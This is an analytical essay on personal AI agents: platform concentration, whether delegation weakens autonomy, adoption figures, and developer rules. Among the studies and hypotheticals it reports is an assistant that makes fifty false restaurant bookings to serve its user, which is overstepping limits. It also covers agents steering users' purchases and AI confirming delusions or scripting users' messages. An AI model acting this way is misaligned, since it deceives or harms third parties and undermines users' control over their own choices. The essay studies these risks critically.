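Personal agents are a small part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which is mainly about AI replacing human labour and judgement. They distinguish power gathering among a few people from power passing to AI systems themselves, and platform agents raise the first concern. These agents also affect boycotts and ethical shopping, which are among the ways people deliberately influence the economy. An agent would weaken a boycott if it ignored it by default, but would strengthen it if it kept track of every boycott its user had joined.

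*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This objection applies to a forecast that human labour will lose most of its value. It does little to answer the worry about platform-owned agents, because existing agents can already make choices for people, such as which hotel to book.

One political advantage of concentrated control is that people know whom to hold responsible. When thousands of separate decisions set a rent, tenants have nobody to blame. Manchon contrasts this with RealPage, which sold landlords software for setting rents. The US Justice Department sued RealPage along with landlords, and a settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar the company from feeding competing landlords' current private data into its models. Similarly, a regulator could sue a company that steers ten million agents,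 whereas suing ten million households would be impractical.

### Public models, open standards and competition rules

Kapoor and colleagues want people to have agents that only their users control and that users can replace or move. They call these "agent advocates" and propose three measures to support them.

One remedy is broad public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. A small company could build an agent on a model it rents from OpenAI, but OpenAI might later change its terms or launch a competing product. Open-weight models reduce that risk, because anyone can download them and keep running their own copy. Since companies may stop releasing such models, Kapoor and colleagues want democratic governments to fund public ones. This would give governments some influence, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to correct the economy can leave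 people more dependent on the state. A minister might want to set an agent's defaults as much as a chief executive would, but users could at least keep an older copy of a downloadable model.

Another measure is open standards that would let agents from different makers work together safely. Credentials would show what an agent can do and who answers for it. "Clearinghouses", modelled on the systems behind card payments, would check agents' transactions for fraud and collusion. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect clearinghouses to turn into new platforms, because each would do only one job. Card payments give some reason to doubt this, since Visa and Mastercard also do one job and dominate it in much of the world.

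Who runs the standards also matters. Anthropic has given the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation. Mousicos reports that platform providers make up the foundation's governing board and that user organisations have no formal standing. Anyone may use the protocol, but companies with an interest in how it develops make those decisions.

Lastly, competition regulators could stop platforms from blocking agents that users have authorised and ensure that users can take their data to another provider. *Delegation Rights* (2026) accepts that a platform may need to restrict agents to prevent fraud, protect privacy or limit the load on its systems. But a blanket ban on agents may also protect the platform from an intermediary that works for the user.

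These measures would make loyal agents easier to build, but would not ensure that every company builds one. Kapoor and colleagues concede that a company could start with a user-controlled agent and later turn it into a platform agent. Zhang and colleagues add that whoever supplies the agent can shape its defaults and decide which services it finds, and so could become the next gatekeeper. They prefer an agent that runs on the user's device, which could give phone makers some of the power that platforms lose. Two of the paper's eleven authors work for Huawei, a phone maker. But Zhang and colleagues also call for safeguards that would limit phone makers, including the ability for users to override the agent's preferences and to change provider without losing its memory.

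Kapoor and colleagues call agent advocates, with suitable safeguards, a Pareto improvement on the default path, meaning that some people would gain and nobody would lose. This claim seems too strong, because platforms would lose revenue and some users would lose a free agent they would have accepted even if it slightly steered their choices.

### Competition, switching and agents at home

One reply is that rival companies will keep each other in check, but the market is concentrated even on the lower of two estimates of ChatGPT's share. Nolan's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026) cites figures from Sensor Tower, an analytics firm, for the AI assistant market at the end of May 2026. ChatGPT had 46.4%, its first time below half, while Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude about 10.3%. Together the three had about 84% of the market. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates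 ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a much larger share for ChatGPT in September, with no rival reaching 10%. Graphite counted sessions on six chatbots, leaving out Meta's, so someone who opens ChatGPT thirty times a day counts thirty times. Sensor Tower's figure probably reflects something closer to the number of users.

Competition also works best on things that customers can see. Agents will probably compete on price, speed and how rarely they buy the wrong product. But users can't reward a company for avoiding a £2 tilt that they can't detect. This reply therefore depends on tests of whether agents steer their users, and on the results reaching people who are choosing an agent.

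Another reply is that dissatisfied users can switch. OODA Loop's *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time* reports Sensor Tower's finding that people are moving between assistants. But an agent that holds passwords, standing instructions and years of memory is harder to replace than a chatbot, which users can leave just by opening a different app.

Agents do make it easier to switch between other services. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who stays with her tax preparer because she would have to explain her finances again to a new one. An agent could explain them for her. But if she changed agents, she might have to explain her finances to the new agent, along with everything else the old one knew. So it matters whether people can take an agent's memory with them, and how many people leave.

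People could also avoid platform agents by running an open-weight model at home. In 2025 Kapoor and colleagues thought it would probably not be feasible for some time to run a capable agent on a user's own device. By February 2026 Zhang and colleagues argued that compact models had made this practical, although the agent would still need outside services to check prices, make bookings and take payments. Few people are likely to set up such an agent themselves, but small companies could do it for them. The agent would also need access to the sites where people shop. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, warn that platforms could block all outside agents and so push users towards the platforms' own agents.

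The most hopeful reply is that agents will make people less dependent on today's platforms. Rothschild and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, imagine every customer with an assistant agent and every business with a service agent. If these agents could deal with each other directly, customers and businesses would have less need of Amazon or Expedia to bring them together. Intermediaries might still offer insurance or settle disputes, but they would have to compete harder because customers could switch easily. Rothschild and colleagues contrast this open "web of agents" with "agentic walled gardens", in which a few companies decide which agents can deal with each other. Those companies could keep out fraudulent sellers and compensate users for an agent's mistakes, but they could also charge heavily for access. Meta took a step towards a walled garden in March 2025, when it gave businesses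 free service agents that only users of its platforms could reach.

Even if agents weakened today's platforms, control could become more concentrated. Amazon's power lies mostly in shopping, Expedia's in travel, OpenTable's in restaurant bookings and Spotify's in music. If people used a single agent for all of these, its owner could gain influence over all four markets.

Pattison and colleagues, including Kolt and Lazar, argue that people should generally be able to send an authorised agent to any online service they are entitled to use. They assume the agent will owe its user a duty of loyalty. If the law granted access without enforcing that duty, Meta's agent, Muse, could use Amazon on the same terms as an agent that answers only to its user. Amazon would lose some of its control over what people buy, possibly to Meta.

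## The view that handing over decisions weakens people, even with a loyal agent

Many complaints about platform agents would disappear if people had agents that worked only for them. Suppose Nadia has one. It is accurate and honest, it takes no commission, and she can replace it whenever she likes. It orders her printer ink, books her holidays, picks a birthday present for her brother and answers her friends' invitations. Some critics of delegation think she could still lose something important.

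Critics worry that handing over decisions weakens a person's autonomy and human agency, even when the AI agent is loyal. Autonomy means living by aims and reasons that a person has formed and would endorse on reflection. Human agency is the ability to form intentions, make choices and affect what happens to oneself. The critics make four separate arguments, about practice, self-discovery, choices that people need to make themselves, and responsibility.

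### What a loyal agent could still cost

In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people develop judgement only by making choices, just as muscles grow stronger only with use. Someone who lets other people choose their plan of life needs no faculty except "the ape-like one of imitation", whereas someone who plans their own life has to observe, predict the likely results, decide, and have the self-control to stick to the decision.

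Mill was writing about custom and public opinion, but he also considered a person whom others guide along a good path and keep out of harm, which is close to Nadia's position. He doubted the worth of such a life, because he thought it matters what people are like as well as what they do. On this view, Nadia's agent could get every booking right and still leave her worse off. Mill wanted people to use what others had learned but to interpret it for themselves. He would probably have had little objection to an agent that set out the evidence and left the decision to her.

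The philosopher Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, cites evidence for part of this view. The economist John List found that the "endowment effect", people's tendency to demand more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it, shrinks with trading experience. So practice can improve at least one kind of judgement. Experiments on AI users have begun to test the separate question of whether people lose judgement they already have when they stop practising.

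Choosing is also one way people find out what they want. Nadia may believe she wants a quiet week by the sea until she compares it with a walking trip and notices which one she keeps thinking about. If her agent books the seaside because she has always gone there, the booking will match its records, but she won't find out whether she would now prefer the walking trip.

Koralus credits this idea to the philosopher Ruth Chang, whose own view goes further. Suppose Nadia has job offers from a museum and a law firm, and neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year from the law firm should make its offer better, but it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par" and argues that a person can give herself a reason to prefer one by committing to it. If Chang is right, even an agent that knew all of Nadia's preferences couldn't find the correct answer, because there isn't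 one until she commits. Liang's dating model treats the user as a fixed point, which an AI clone copies more or less accurately, but for some choices that point may not exist yet.

Other choices have value partly because a particular person made them. Suppose the agent searches years of messages from Nadia's brother and finds him a book he likes more than anything she would have picked. He may be a little hurt to learn that she didn't know what it was until he unwrapped it. A friend who invites her to dinner wants to know whether she would like to come, and won't find out if her agent accepts because Thursday is free. A better agent wouldn't prevent these losses, because they don't come from mistakes. The brother and the friend bear part of the loss, so Nadia's willingness to delegate doesn't settle whether she should.

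Delegation can also make it unclear who is responsible. In an interview in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants* (Hendrix, 2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor imagines someone asking an assistant to book a quiet restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant reserves a table, then makes fifty more bookings under false names to keep the room empty. It is loyal to its user at the expense of the restaurant and everyone else who wanted a table. The user made a reasonable request and didn't foresee the method. Blaming the software achieves nothing, and the developer presumably never told it to make false bookings.

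### Overwhelmed without help, steered with it

Koralus thinks it would be a mistake to respond to these arguments by simply having people choose more for themselves, because modern life presents them with more choices, and higher stakes, than they can think through. They become overwhelmed and lose agency without help, especially if they have to compete with people who use agents. But if an agent helps them, they risk losing autonomy, because the way it frames and ranks their options may gradually set their priorities. Koralus borrows the phrase "autocomplete for life" for this outcome.

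An agent could steer its user even if the company behind it weren't greedy. Koralus mainly criticises the "nudge", an idea that Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made popular. A nudge changes how a choice is presented so that people are more likely to choose well, without removing any options. For example, an employer may enrol everyone in a pension scheme unless they opt out. Koralus accepts that nobody can consider every choice and that some defaults are useful. But whoever designs a nudge relies on assumptions about how the world works and what is good for people. A pension nudge affects one decision, but an agent that nudged its user could affect nearly all of them, leaving the user few chances to discover that those assumptions were wrong.

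Pensions also illustrate how people might get out of practice. For much of the twentieth century, many employees expected a final-salary pension and had little to decide. After reforms, they had to plan for themselves, and Koralus thinks the old arrangement had probably left them less able to do so. The history doesn't establish this, because planning for retirement is hard even for people who have always had to do it.

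Koralus cites a 2022 analysis by Maier and colleagues that found no evidence that nudges have an effect, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But an agent's defaults can take effect without persuading anyone. If Nadia's agent books refundable rooms by default, she will get them unless she objects.

Koralus proposes agents that question their users as a good philosophy tutor questions a student. The tutor makes sure the student has faced the main questions about a subject, but the student is free to answer them differently from the tutor. Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. Roughly, a person has reached it when considering further relevant questions would not change their judgement.

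In one of the paper's examples, a customer in a hurry usually uses a food-delivery app to order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and would probably make the same choice after long thought. Then the app shows a large banner about the most popular dishes in the area, and the customer, worried about missing out, orders one of those instead. The banner may be truthful, but it leads the customer to place an order they wouldn't stand by on reflection. An agent therefore has to ask questions that bring people closer to a judgement they would keep, because supplying facts or asking just any questions is not enough.

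Taken literally, this could be exhausting, and an agent that asked about everything would fail Simon's test of saving attention. Koralus says people should respond to relevant questions when they come up but needn't go looking for them. Someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to ask whether there is better company at another table. A carefully stocked fridge also reduces the need for questions, because its owner will probably approve of whatever they take out. Standing instructions that Nadia had thought about carefully could likewise reduce how often her agent needs to ask her.

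However, choosing which questions to ask can also steer people, and Koralus acknowledges that a tutor's own opinions influence that choice. Nadia's agent could ask whether she can afford the walking trip and never ask whether she would regret missing it. Koralus therefore wants users to own their agents and to choose among sets of questions that different communities have developed. This would limit any one company's influence, but users might still not notice a slanted question.

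The proposal is also untested. Koralus cites a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues as an early sign that it could work. In that study, conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This is good evidence that AI can change minds, but a skilled manipulator can do that too. If a questioning agent did work, it would give its user practice at judging and help with self-discovery. It could also make responsibility clearer, because someone who has answered the main questions about a decision can hardly claim that the agent made it.

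### Which abilities grow and which shrink

In *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Schrage claims that every delegated action strengthens some human capacities and weakens others. An agent that makes it easier to act on impulse encourages impulsive decisions. One that asks about assumptions and trade-offs may feel slower, but its user gets better at thinking about them. Similarly, Nadia might get worse at comparing hotels and better at explaining what she wants from a holiday. Schrage's claim is more precise than Mill's comparison with muscles because it deals with particular abilities and allows for gains.

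Schrage offers no data for the claim, and "every" is hard to believe. Ordering printer ink through an agent probably doesn't noticeably change any ability. The paper is more convincing about why a loyal agent is hard to define. It draws on a 1978 article in which Thomas Schelling described a person as several selves with conflicting wishes, such as the one who starts a diet and the one who eats ice cream at midnight, so an agent that helps one self works against the other.

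Schrage describes a finance chief who tells an agent to flag any supplier renewal above a 5% threshold before accepting it. At 11 p.m., the same person orders the agent to accept one anyway. Both instructions come from the user, so loyalty alone doesn't determine which to follow. In Schrage's design, the agent records the conflict and shows it to the user instead of obeying or refusing.

The agent should often follow the earlier rule, because the user would endorse it on reflection. In such cases delegation can strengthen autonomy. Someone who tells an agent never to order takeaway after ten is doing what Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. But the finance chief may have learned something that evening, such as that the supplier's only competitor has gone out of business. An agent that always enforced earlier instructions would stop people from changing their minds for good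 reasons.

Schrage also suggests a way to keep users thinking, called "Reflective Escrow". The agent does the work but holds back the result until the user submits a revised instruction. The revision has to change an assumption, a constraint, a trade-off or the standard for success, not just the wording. Schrage reserves this step for consequential conflicts, so most actions would go through without it. The step would give people practice that delegation might otherwise take away. But a user who got the instruction right the first time has nothing to revise, and may learn to invent a change to get the result.

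Whether people are still thinking is also hard to measure. Schrage imagines the finance chief clearing seventeen recommendations after midnight. If the finance chief revised only one, the rate of deference to the agent was about 94%. Schrage points out that this rate fits both an expert with good reason to trust the agent and someone who has stopped paying attention.

### People have always had help

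One reply to the critics is that people have always handed over decisions. Patients rely on doctors, savers rely on brokers, and in many marriages one person books all the holidays. Rich families in Mill's day had servants to buy their food and lay out their clothes, and making those choices themselves would probably have done little for their judgement.

This is a good answer to the claim that delegation always weakens people, but it is less convincing when one agent takes over small decisions in every part of life. A broker's client still gets plenty of practice at judging by choosing food, clothes and friends, and Nadia might not get that practice.

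People also discuss decisions with the humans who help them. A doctor may ask whether a patient would prefer a longer life or fewer side effects, and the patient may not have known until then. If a husband books the same beach holiday four years in a row, his spouse will probably object. People discover what they want partly through such conversations, and they don't have them with an agent that works silently.

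The comparison with human helpers supports the critics on gifts. An executive who has his secretary choose his wife's anniversary present is a stock example of a neglectful husband, however good the secretary's taste. The comparison also fails on responsibility. A secretary who made fifty false bookings would know it was wrong and could be sacked, and a broker can lose a licence. Software can't share the blame, so courts or lawmakers have to divide it among the user, the operator and the developer.

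In *Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher considered several objections to such tools and found none decisive, though he thought some concerns were legitimate. How much it matters to lose an ability depends largely on why the ability is valuable. Some abilities matter mainly for their results, so forgetting how to compare hotel prices is a loss to Nadia only if she may one day have to do it without her agent. Other activities are worth doing for their own sake, so someone who loves maps and hands over the planning of a trip loses something even if the agent never fails.

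Danaher's distinction greatly narrows Mill's argument. But even if her agent is always available, Nadia still needs to be able to tell whether it is doing a good job, because she can't safely leave that judgement to the agent. To notice that her holidays have become dull, she needs some experience of choosing them. The distinction also helps less with self-discovery, because people often can't tell which activities they value for their own sake until they have tried them.

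Danaher also discussed the philosopher Evan Selinger's criticism of apps that automatically send affectionate messages to a partner. This criticism is strong if the message matters only because the sender was thinking of the recipient. It is much weaker when an assistant reminds someone to phone their mother, because the reminder leads to a real conversation.

Supporters of agents can also reply that people can put the effort they save on small choices into larger ones. If the agent deals with ink and insurance, Nadia has an evening free to think about the museum job or find her brother's present herself. Her brother won't value the present any less because an agent bought her ink. She can also take more responsibility if she spends some of the time checking actions that might hurt other people. But she may not use the time in these ways. In a study of American households by Blank and colleagues,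 the time that people appeared to save with ChatGPT went to leisure.

The effort people save by delegating small choices does less to make up for the practice they lose. People choose a career or a home only a few times, so they can't learn much from large choices alone, and mistakes on small ones do less harm. A teenager who wastes £20 on bad shoes learns something about money before having to rent a flat. But psychologists have mostly found that practice at one task does little to improve performance on very different tasks. If so, choosing ink does little for anyone's ability to choose a career. It would make sense for people to keep practising on small choices that resemble the large ones, such as managing a monthly budget, and to delegate the rest.

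### Printer ink and birthday presents

The critics' objections hardly apply to a purchase like printer ink. Nadia has no hidden feelings about ink to discover, nobody would care whether she chose it herself, and choosing it gives her almost no practice at making decisions. Mill's argument would apply only if she delegated so many small choices, of so many kinds, that she hardly chose anything herself.

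Responsibility is a separate concern because a choice that is trivial for the user, such as the restaurant booking in Vallor's example, can still harm other people. The risk depends mostly on what the agent can do to get the result. An agent buying ink at a fixed price has few ways to hurt anybody, but one that negotiates or sends messages in the user's name has more.

The argument about self-discovery holds for choices where a person's wishes are still unsettled. These can be large, such as choosing between two jobs, or small, such as choosing clothes. A nineteen-year-old buying clothes may be working out who they are, while the same person at fifty may just want more of what they already wear. An agent that relies on past purchases suits the fifty-year-old much better, and it may narrow a young person's tastes.

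Choosing in person remains valuable only when the choice expresses who someone is or what they feel about somebody else. In those cases the argument against handing over the decision is very strong, because no improvement in the agent can replace the person's own choice. The agent can still suggest three books for Nadia's brother and explain why he might like each of them, as long as Nadia cares which one he gets.

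People differ in which products they care about choosing, and a keen cook may care a great deal about tomatoes. An agent's designer therefore can't decide for everyone which choices are trivial. Users have to decide for themselves which ones to keep making, and that takes some of the judgement that Mill wanted people to exercise. A sensible default would be for the agent to ask before choosing anything meant for another person.

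### How experts rated the loss of human agency

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, including "loss of human agency and autonomy". Their definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control. Either could leave people feeling disempowered, less able to shape a fulfilling life, or mentally weaker. The definition includes Mill's concern about judgement, but also institutions using AI to make decisions about people, so the ratings aren't specifically about personal agents.

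The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, which for 127 of them included the loss of human agency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things such as democracy or privacy. They answered once assuming that nobody would add safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards.

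The panel was more worried about a few parties gaining power than about individuals losing the ability to run their own lives. Concentration of power was among the five most severe risks and the five that experts most often named as a top concern, while loss of human agency was on neither list. With safeguards, the average estimated probability of catastrophic harm was 11% for concentration of power and between 5% and 10% for loss of human agency.

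Even 5% is a very high probability for a catastrophe within five years. It may well be too high, because specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, as Saeri and colleagues note.

The low ranking is weak evidence against the critics' four arguments, because the severity scale has no category for people who lose practice at judging or never find out what they want. Its ten kinds of harm include deaths, financial losses and damage to democratic norms. If agents chose every birthday present in a country, the severity score could still be close to zero. The related risk of relying too heavily on AI came 20th for severity but 8th among the experts' concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some experts may have worried about harms that the scale doesn't fully capture, though people may also have picked risks outside their own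 fields that came easily to mind.

The experts disagreed about who should prevent the loss of human agency. One held users primarily responsible and wanted them to learn to think critically when they delegate. Another gave developers the highest responsibility rating, because their designs determine how much autonomy people keep. For most of the 24 risks, the panel put more responsibility on developers and governments than on users. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share responsibility, they can end up with none of them taking it. If the user and the developer blame each other for fifty false bookings, the restaurant may have to bear the cost of the empty tables.

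## How much people hand over, and whether they stay in charge

The critics' arguments matter in practice only if people let agents decide. Someone who asks ChatGPT which kettle to buy, reads two reviews and orders one herself has delegated very little. Someone who taps "approve" after Muse puts a kettle in the basket has handed over most of the choice but kept a veto. Only someone whose agent buys the kettle without asking has handed over the whole choice. Surveys and sales figures often don't distinguish between these three cases, which explains much of the disagreement about how fast delegation is spreading.

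### What people say they would let an agent do

For its 2026 survey *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?*, the consultancy EY questioned more than 18,000 people in 23 countries. In the previous six months, 16% had used AI that acted for them. That figure overstates the use of personal agents, because EY's examples of such AI include self-driving vehicles and taxis, which 9% had used.

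EY found that 7% of people in Australia and 5% in New Zealand had let an agent buy something for them. Slightly more, 10% and 7%, had let AI refill a shopping basket and pay for it, though some of them may have been thinking of an ordinary repeat order. EY classes both countries as slow adopters, so both shares are probably higher elsewhere.

People were most willing to delegate where they could easily tell whether the agent had done well. Worldwide, 36% would prefer AI to apply discounts automatically at the checkout, and 34% would let it sort out a customer service problem, but only 21% would let it book a doctor's appointment. EY also asked what people wanted from AI. Faster service and lower prices were chosen by 57% each, and fewer decisions to make by 25%. This slightly weakens the view that agents free attention, since few people seem to regard choosing as the main burden, although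 people who want faster service also want time back.

Shoppers are warier when an agent would spend their money on something personal. Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, cites a Vogue Business survey in which only 31% would let an agent shop for them, even if it understood their taste and knew what they had bought before. In the same survey, 72% would not share their card details, and only 2% found that AI consistently understood their style. Sataua doesn't give the sample size. The survey covered fashion and beauty, where many people enjoy choosing, so it is weak evidence about routine purchases such as printer ink.

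Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen (2026), in *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags*, report that most shoppers verify an AI recommendation before they buy, especially when the product is expensive or affects their health. Checking selectively in this way is roughly what makes sense when some mistakes are more serious than others.

### What they did in the last week of November

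The 2026 holiday sales were the first since Muse appeared. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders between 26 and 30 November as in the 2025 peak season, at online shops that use the company's fraud checks. But agents hardly bought anything in 2025. If they had placed one order in a million then, they would still place only about one in 5,000 now.

Forter's page doesn't give agents' share of all orders, and two published estimates differ by a factor of about 25. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American Black Friday spending, puts agents' share at 0.4% of online transactions, or one in 250. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts it at about one order in 6,150.

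Huxiu's figures don't fit together well. It reports that agents accounted for 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of the money spent, which would make their orders about half the usual size. Yet it also reports that the average agent order is more than twice as large as an ordinary one, and Forter's averages are $218 for agent orders and $98 for ordinary ones. At those prices, 0.4% of transactions would account for about 0.9% of the money. The shares and the averages probably describe different sets of orders. In all the estimates, however, people placed more than 99% of orders themselves.

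Far more people used AI for advice. According to Manic, more than half of Black Friday shoppers used it to choose. *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reports that one in five began their Cyber Week shopping with it. Both figures can be right, since many people turn to AI only after looking elsewhere.

Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) counts visits to American online shops by people who clicked a link in an AI service. These visits rose 91% in a year. They were 72% more likely to end in a purchase than visits from other sources, such as email and paid search, up from 17% a year earlier. The visitors also spent 94% more time browsing and looked at 47% more pages. They don't seem to accept the first suggestion blindly, although people may use AI mainly for purchases that need more research anyway.

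Agents placed large orders as well as small ones. On Forter's network, 26% of agents' orders came to less than $50, 28% came to $200 or more, and the average travel order was $509. Given the money at stake, people should check the larger purchases before they pay. Forter's figures don't show whether they did, because it counts any order an agent placed, whether or not the user approved it first.

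### Keeping the last click

Huxiu's analysis concludes from this that AI may change how people decide what to buy without ever needing to take over the payment, and that people will go on pressing the pay button themselves. Online shops have already made paying very easy, and the slow part of shopping is comparing laptops or fitting flights around hotels.

Muse has been downloaded widely, but agents still place very few orders. Faisal (2026), in *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday*, reports that Muse had passed 20 million downloads by the end of November and was again the top free app in the United States. Forter found that it placed 53% of agents' orders in the week to 29 November. Total agent orders at the end of November were 16 times their level in the first week of September, but that period includes the launch of Muse, which is unlikely to be repeated. Many people who downloaded Muse evidently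 use it for things other than shopping or have stopped using it.

The sceptics are therefore right about payment so far. Three months is too short to tell whether they will stay right, because people may need longer to get used to letting software spend their money, as they did with banking and buying shoes online.

People can still make the final click after an AI has made most of the choice, as happened with the hotel in Leeds. Figures for agent sales also leave out people who let a chatbot narrow the options and then buy by hand. More than half of shoppers used AI to choose on Black Friday, so the number of choices that a few models influence is likely to be hundreds of times larger than the number of orders that agents place. A low count of agent purchases therefore eases worries about runaway spending much more than worries about who narrows the options.

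### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sales figures also can't show whether people who delegate end up with what they wanted. The largest body of evidence on that comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

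They count a person as disempowered in a situation if the person's beliefs about it are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. They illustrate this with a plan to clear a forest. An AI might convince a local resident that the land is only scrub. Or the resident might know it is a forest but absorb the AI's view of how much forests matter. Or the resident might know and care, but lack time and submit an AI-drafted public comment that doesn't express what they think.

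Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so the study mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. Any visit to a doctor has this potential too, because the doctor controls both the prescription and much of what the patient understands about the illness, but such visits usually cause no harm.

The researchers first used a small AI model to set aside conversations unrelated to the subject, such as routine technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential harm in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also checked for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as a user returning to express regret.

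| Kind of distortion | What "severe" potential means | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

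Severe cases are rare, but chatbots have a great many users. If people held 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would come to 76,000.

Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest potential for distortion, as critics of delegation would expect. About 8% of them had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. Among distortions of actions, the most common pattern was "complete scripting", in which the AI wrote a message that the user apparently sent word for word. Some users repeatedly asked for the next message to send in a courtship and how many hours to wait before sending it. In about fifty instances in one group, people sent a partner or relative something that the AI had drafted or coached. They often regretted it at once because it hadn't sounded like them.

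Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of Claude conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had rated replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At least at first, users liked the conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, giving them a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. A developer that trains its model on such ratings may therefore teach it to take over more. People may also want to defer, as Sunstein's defence of choosing not to choose would suggest, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether someone was relieved to hand over a decision or pleased to be flattered. Potential for disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations over the year, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed.

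Rare events are hard to count accurately when the model rating them makes even occasional mistakes. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is good enough for most purposes. But if it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up 0.05% of all conversations, about two-thirds of the 0.076%. In a small example of this problem from the study, the model looked for people who treated the AI as their master but also picked out people who made the AI call *them* master.

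Other limits make the measured rate lower than the true rate. The researchers saw one conversation at a time, so they missed anyone who regretted a message but didn't go back to tell Claude. Most people who had adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended.

The study also leaves out what Mill cared about most, the habit of choosing. Someone who slowly lost that habit but was content with every result would not appear in the figures, because Sharma and colleagues treat the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to live by their values. They compare other losses to forgetting how to navigate by the stars once one has GPS. The study also doesn't compare these users with people who took their troubles to a friend, and friends also call people's partners toxic and tell them what to text.

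Claude's users in these conversations generally had to send the messages themselves. A personal agent can send messages directly, which removes the user's chance to read a draft and notice something they wouldn't say.

### Rules written for everyone at once

Whether people stay in charge depends heavily on when an agent acts on its own, when it asks its user first, and what it does if the two disagree. Developers write rules for these situations, and some publish them.

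In a new constitution for Claude published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives while also caring about their long-term wellbeing. Claude may say that it disagrees with an instruction, but should then normally carry it out. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards letting them decide. During long tasks, Anthropic would like Claude to avoid the delay of stopping to ask, and instead to keep working and make its choices easy to reverse. The main exception is just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

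OpenAI's Model Spec covers similar ground. The autumn 2025 version limits an agent to an agreed "scope of autonomy", which can include how much it may spend, which side effects are acceptable and when it must check back. Under the spec, the model should point out a likely mistake but leave the final decision to the user. The two companies differ mostly in emphasis, with OpenAI relying more on limits agreed in advance and Anthropic more on the model's judgement at the time. Agreed limits are easier for users to understand and enforce, but nobody can foresee every case.

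Both sets of rules work as policies for all of a model's users, because the model responds in much the same way to everyone who sends a similar message. Anthropic accounts for this in its guidance by suggesting that Claude imagine all the people who might plausibly send a particular message and ask which response would be best across all of them.

Suppose a thousand people tell their agents to cancel a gym membership. For 950 of them the decision is final, but the other fifty will rejoin within a month and each pay a £40 fee. If every agent asks "Are you sure?", and answering takes eighteen seconds, the question takes five hours in total. If it persuades half of the fifty not to cancel, it saves £1,000. Asking is worthwhile unless these people value their time at more than £200 an hour.

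A human assistant wouldn't do this calculation. She would know that her employer always wants to quit the gym in January, so she would ask him in particular. With a shared model, one team sets the rule for all thousand people. The team can do this more carefully than any assistant could, but if it gets the rule wrong, everyone gets the same mistake. An agent with a good memory of its user, including the January habit, could recover some of the assistant's advantage, though that memory can also work against the user.

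### When the user changes course

A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test by Sturgeon and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure it. The test covers six kinds of behaviour: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. Language models write the simulated users' messages, check them, and grade the replies.

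The assistants tested gave low to moderate support for human agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values, so a single ranking of developers would mislead. More capable models weren't consistently better, and neither were models trained more to follow instructions. This suggests developers have to aim for these behaviours specifically. The results are a year old, and the models have since been replaced. The scores also depend on another model's standard for good support. A user who wants a quick answer might not welcome an assistant that encourages learning.

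In a newer study, *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested what happens when a user changes their mind after an assistant has got to know them. Six models held a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee called Alex. In one version, the executive insisted throughout that the removal had been right, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back.

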